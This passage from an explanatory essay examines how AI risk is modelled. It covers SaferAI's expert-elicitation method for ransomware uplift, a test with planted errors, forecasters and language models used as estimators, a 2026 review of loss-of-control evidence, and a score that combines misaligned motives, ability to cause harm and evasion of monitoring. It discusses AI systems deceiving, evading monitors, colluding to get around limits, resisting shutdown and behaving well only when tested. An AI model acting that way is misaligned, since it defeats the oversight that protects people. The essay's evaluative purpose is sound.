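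Experiments can check some of a risk model's inputs. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task, such as hacking, with and without an AI system. Analysts can write down their risk model's predictions before they see the results. For loss of control, the equivalent would be contained tests of whether an AI system can complete single steps, such as copying itself to another computer or getting past a monitor. These tests could improve a risk model's inputs much as generator records do for a reactor, though they would not show whether the model included every route to loss of control.

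### From a test score to a risk estimate

The six-step method by Murray and colleagues comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. It relies heavily on expert judgement, and SaferAI has so far used it mainly to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals.

Analysts choose a scenario, such as a skilled criminal group that attacks small firms with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). They break it into the number of groups, the attacks each group makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack. They use past incidents, where possible, to estimate each of these assuming nobody uses AI. Then they pick a measure of AI ability, usually a published set of hacking tasks. Experts estimate how each part of the scenario would change if criminals had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.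 Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol for the fifth step, in which experts give private estimates in two rounds. For every part and every level of AI ability, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a level of confidence. With 20 parts and five levels, each expert gives 400 numbers per round. Murray and colleagues report that one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

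The experts get some practice at calibration, and skilled forecasters question their reasoning, but the final calculation weights every expert equally. SaferAI therefore has no performance scores to show whose ranges deserve trust. It could obtain some for cybercrime by asking the experts about past ransomware attacks. The method would also be harder to apply to loss of control because, as Murray and colleagues note, there is no baseline without AI in that case, and the baseline is where most of the historical data enters the cybercrime models.

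SaferAI also ran a small test with planted errors, a kind of test that nuclear reviewers have apparently never faced. The team replaced three of 12 probabilities with false values, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert, warning him that some values might be false.

| Stage of the attack | SaferAI's estimate | False value | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attackers' software on victims' machines | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
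| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to use for extortion | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three false values, each time in the right direction. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity, but the evidence is thin. A reviewer who caught only 37% of such errors would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. The paper gives his comments on only the false values, so a reader can't tell whether he objected just as often to the nine genuine ones. The warning probably made him more suspicious than a reviewer would normally be. SaferAI's own estimates were also guesses, which the team marked as weakly sourced, so the test measured whether the reviewer agreed with the team, not whether either was right.

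Even so, this kind of experiment could measure peer review's detection rate, and it would be cheap to repeat with more reviewers and no warning. It would be harder to do for loss of control. A cybersecurity expert can tell that 90% is too high because they have seen criminals gain administrator rights many times, but nobody has comparable experience of an AI system evading its developer for a month.

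### Adding up the parts or asking for the total

In a public exchange with SaferAI, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger questioned whether breaking the risk into parts improves the estimate. He suspected that experts would do better if someone described the AI system to them and asked directly how much damage to expect in a year.

Roger's main concern was that multiplying narrow estimates leaves out how people react. Suppose AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds. If nothing else changed, SaferAI's calculation would double the damage. But easier profits might lead criminals to attack three times as often, which would multiply the damage by six. Alarmed firms might respond by improving their defences enough to halve the success rate, which would reduce the damage to three times the original. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for these reactions, at least roughly.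 Roger also argued that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organiser's model hides that disagreement.

SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to reason about. When experts estimate a total, each may imagine a different scenario, so their answers can differ even if they agree on the facts. SaferAI cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, but accepted that this might not apply here. It also wants to know which part of an attack contributes most to the risk, which a single total can't show.

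Roger's objection seems stronger for estimating total risk, and SaferAI's reply seems stronger for finding weak points. SaferAI accepts in its paper that detailed models inevitably miss some routes that an expert's overall judgement might have covered. It would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the overall ones to correct the detailed ones, but it has not had the time or money. For cybercrime, a study could test which kind is more accurate by having two groups of experts predict next year's ransomware losses, one directly and one in parts, and then comparing their predictions with the actual losses.

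Both sides accept that loss of control differs from the nuclear case. A reactor analyst can multiply failure rates from component records to estimate how often two safeguards fail together, and the result is more accurate than a direct guess. For loss of control, the inputs are about as uncertain as the total. The 2025 paper presented the six-step method as suitable for loss of control, but SaferAI has since said that it is pursuing a more qualitative approach there, which seems wise until someone can specify the steps that lead to loss of control.

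### Forecasters and language models as experts

Organisers could also consult superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Workshop participants thought some superforecasters could match specialists on certain questions. It is still unclear whether they could judge technical matters, such as how much an AI system helps with one stage of an attack.

Forecasters' record on AI progress gives some grounds for caution. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at about 2% and the specialists at about 9%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on several standard tests.

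Predictions like these could serve as seed questions because their answers are now known. They would help identify forecasters whose ranges for AI progress were too low. But many of these forecasts were wrong for the same reason, that AI progressed faster than people expected, so 20 of them might provide only as much information as a few independent questions. Predicting test scores is also a different skill from judging whether a system would resist being shut down. The Institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how much long-term risk they saw, so performance weights would probably not have settled their disagreement about catastrophe.

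Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are a much cheaper source of estimates. SaferAI gave one language model the profiles of five invented cybersecurity experts in turn, had it reason through each question and averaged the answers. For two sets of hacking tasks that test similar abilities, the estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. They also followed the same trend as one group of human experts' estimates, but matched a second group's less closely. Consistent estimates would be expected from a single language model, although Murray and colleagues treat the consistency as encouraging. The five profiles share the same training, so they are far from equivalent to five independent experts.

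Seed questions can measure a language model's calibration more precisely than an expert's, because a model can answer thousands of them, while a panel of experts tires after a few dozen. The organiser must use questions whose answers became known after the model's training, because the model may have memorised earlier answers. Jackson and colleagues mention ForecastBench, a project that compares human and AI forecasts in a broadly similar way, but it has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. They also cite research that found language models biased towards well-documented subjects and inconsistent with one another.

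A more basic problem is that the estimates come from language models, the same kind of system whose risk is in question. This mainly risks biasing cybercrime estimates, but it could make loss-of-control estimates useless. A deceptive system could answer the seed questions accurately, receive a high weight and then understate the one risk that the organiser can't check. Jackson and colleagues would combine language models with human experts rather than exclude the models. Using systems from several developers, including older and less capable ones, would also help, although systems trained on similar text may still make the same mistakes.

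### What the tests of 2026 can support

Even good experts need evidence to estimate the risk of loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the quality of that evidence in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October. The review covers 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to self-replicate. Three of the reviewers scored each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory.

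They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses, not that the risk is unlikely. Strategic deception had the broadest support, though it was often unclear whether a system was pursuing a goal or following a pattern suggested by an artificial set-up. The two studies of self-copying had opposite findings.

The verdict on situational awareness is the most sensitive to the scoring. Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it, including whether it is being tested. Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly implausible", partly because tests can't easily separate self-knowledge from memorised text. Stricter scoring would lower the rating to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could raise it to "weakly plausible". Risk modellers need a reliable assessment of this property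 because it affects how far they can trust every other test. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it can't settle METR's later concern that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested.

None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use. For the most dangerous properties, such grounds may never exist, because no responsible researcher would release a system to test whether it escapes. A lack of strong evidence is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a drug or an aircraft part.

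Uuk and colleagues also declined to combine the eight properties into one estimate, because no validated model specifies how they combine. An event tree is such a model for the invented reactor, where everyone can agree that the fuel is safe as long as either the generators or the steam pump works. But no one knows whether deception and self-copying together would be enough for a lasting loss of control, or whether a system would also need money, allies or careless staff.

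The review's three raters scored the studies separately, but they may have seen the same AI-written list of each study's weaknesses before they finished. Errors in that list could have affected all three raters, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence that the scores are right. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the list was a partly shared input.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University and other institutions, have proposed and tested a way to combine the evidence. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, published in November, they score AI systems on three factors: misaligned motives, the ability to cause harm and the ability to evade monitoring. They measure these with 29 sets of tasks and multiply the three results because they reason that loss of control requires all three.

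To check the score, they built 20 risky scenarios with 20 variations each and ran them in contained simulations. In one group of scenarios, several AI systems could cooperate to get around limits that none could easily overcome alone. A run counted as a failure only if the system achieved the harmful aim and a monitor, an older language model, missed it. Across 13 AI systems, the score's correlation with the average failure rate was 0.84. For individual systems in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

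This is the partial validation that Jackson and colleagues had called for, and few other risk measures for AI have been tested this way. But with only 13 systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95, and the range should be wider still because five of the systems are versions of the same developer's Qwen model. The team also built each scenario from the same aspects that the score measures. For example, a scenario might require power-seeking, hacking skill and deception, and the matching score would come from shorter tests of those three. The result therefore supports the claim that short tests can predict behaviour in longer ones, but it can't show that the list of aspects is complete. A more demanding test would use scenarios designed by a team that had never seen the list.

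Evaluation awareness could also produce a high correlation by itself. A system that recognised both the short tests and the simulations could behave well in both. Its low score on the tests would then match its low failure rate in the simulations, even if it were dangerous in use.

The score is also not a probability. If a system scores 0.3 for motive, 0.5 for ability and 0.4 for evasion, the product is 0.06, but this does not mean a 6% chance of losing control. Dividing every score by 1,000 would leave the correlation unchanged, so the correlation can't show that the scores are probabilities. Huang and colleagues have evidence that their score can rank AI systems by how badly they behave in simulations, but a regulator would need different evidence to judge whether a system met a limit. The test included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and all three developers had newer models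 by the time the paper appeared.

### What an imperfect model is good for

The strongest argument for building these models anyway is that people already make decisions about AI risk, and without a model they rely on unwritten assumptions. Jackson and colleagues point out that much of the benefit comes before anyone adds numbers. Drawing the path from an AI system's abilities to a disaster shows which steps have supporting evidence.

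An estimate of how much a precaution reduces risk can also be accurate when the estimate of total risk is badly wrong. Suppose a route to disaster requires an AI agent to attempt something harmful, have the access to do it, get past a monitor and finish before staff can stop it. If a better monitor misses 5% of attempts instead of 20%, the risk from that route falls to a quarter, whatever the other three probabilities are. The developer can compare this reduction with the cost of other precautions without knowing the total risk. The comparison fails if the agents most likely to attempt harm are also the best at hiding it. The new monitor might still miss 40% of their attempts, as the old one did, and the apparent improvement would come entirely from catching clumsy agents that posed less danger.

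SaferAI's ransomware model has produced findings of this kind. Criminals without AI are more likely to fail at gaining administrator rights than at spreading from one machine to others. The experts expected the reverse for criminals using the best AI systems of late 2025, which suggests that defenders should not base their spending only on where attacks used to fail. Huang and colleagues used their score similarly, to direct extra training and monitoring at each system's weakest aspects, and reduced failures in their simulations without making the systems less useful.

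Critics can fairly object that people trust a numerical estimate more than they should. Some of the workshop's participants worried that very detailed models would give a false sense of accuracy, and SaferAI advises against basing decisions directly on its estimates without further validation. An AI developer could use a low estimate of loss-of-control risk to reassure the public, as the NRC once did with the Reactor Safety Study.

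It is also easier to show that a published number is wrong than to show that a word like "low" is. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, that is strong evidence against the model. One of their own models predicts that a type of ransomware attack will become much more common once AI systems master a particular set of hacking tasks, and security firms would notice a rise that large. Developers could make similar predictions about smaller events that might precede loss of control. For example, before testing a new system, a developer could publish how often it expects the system to take unauthorised actions, and outsiders could compare the prediction with the results.
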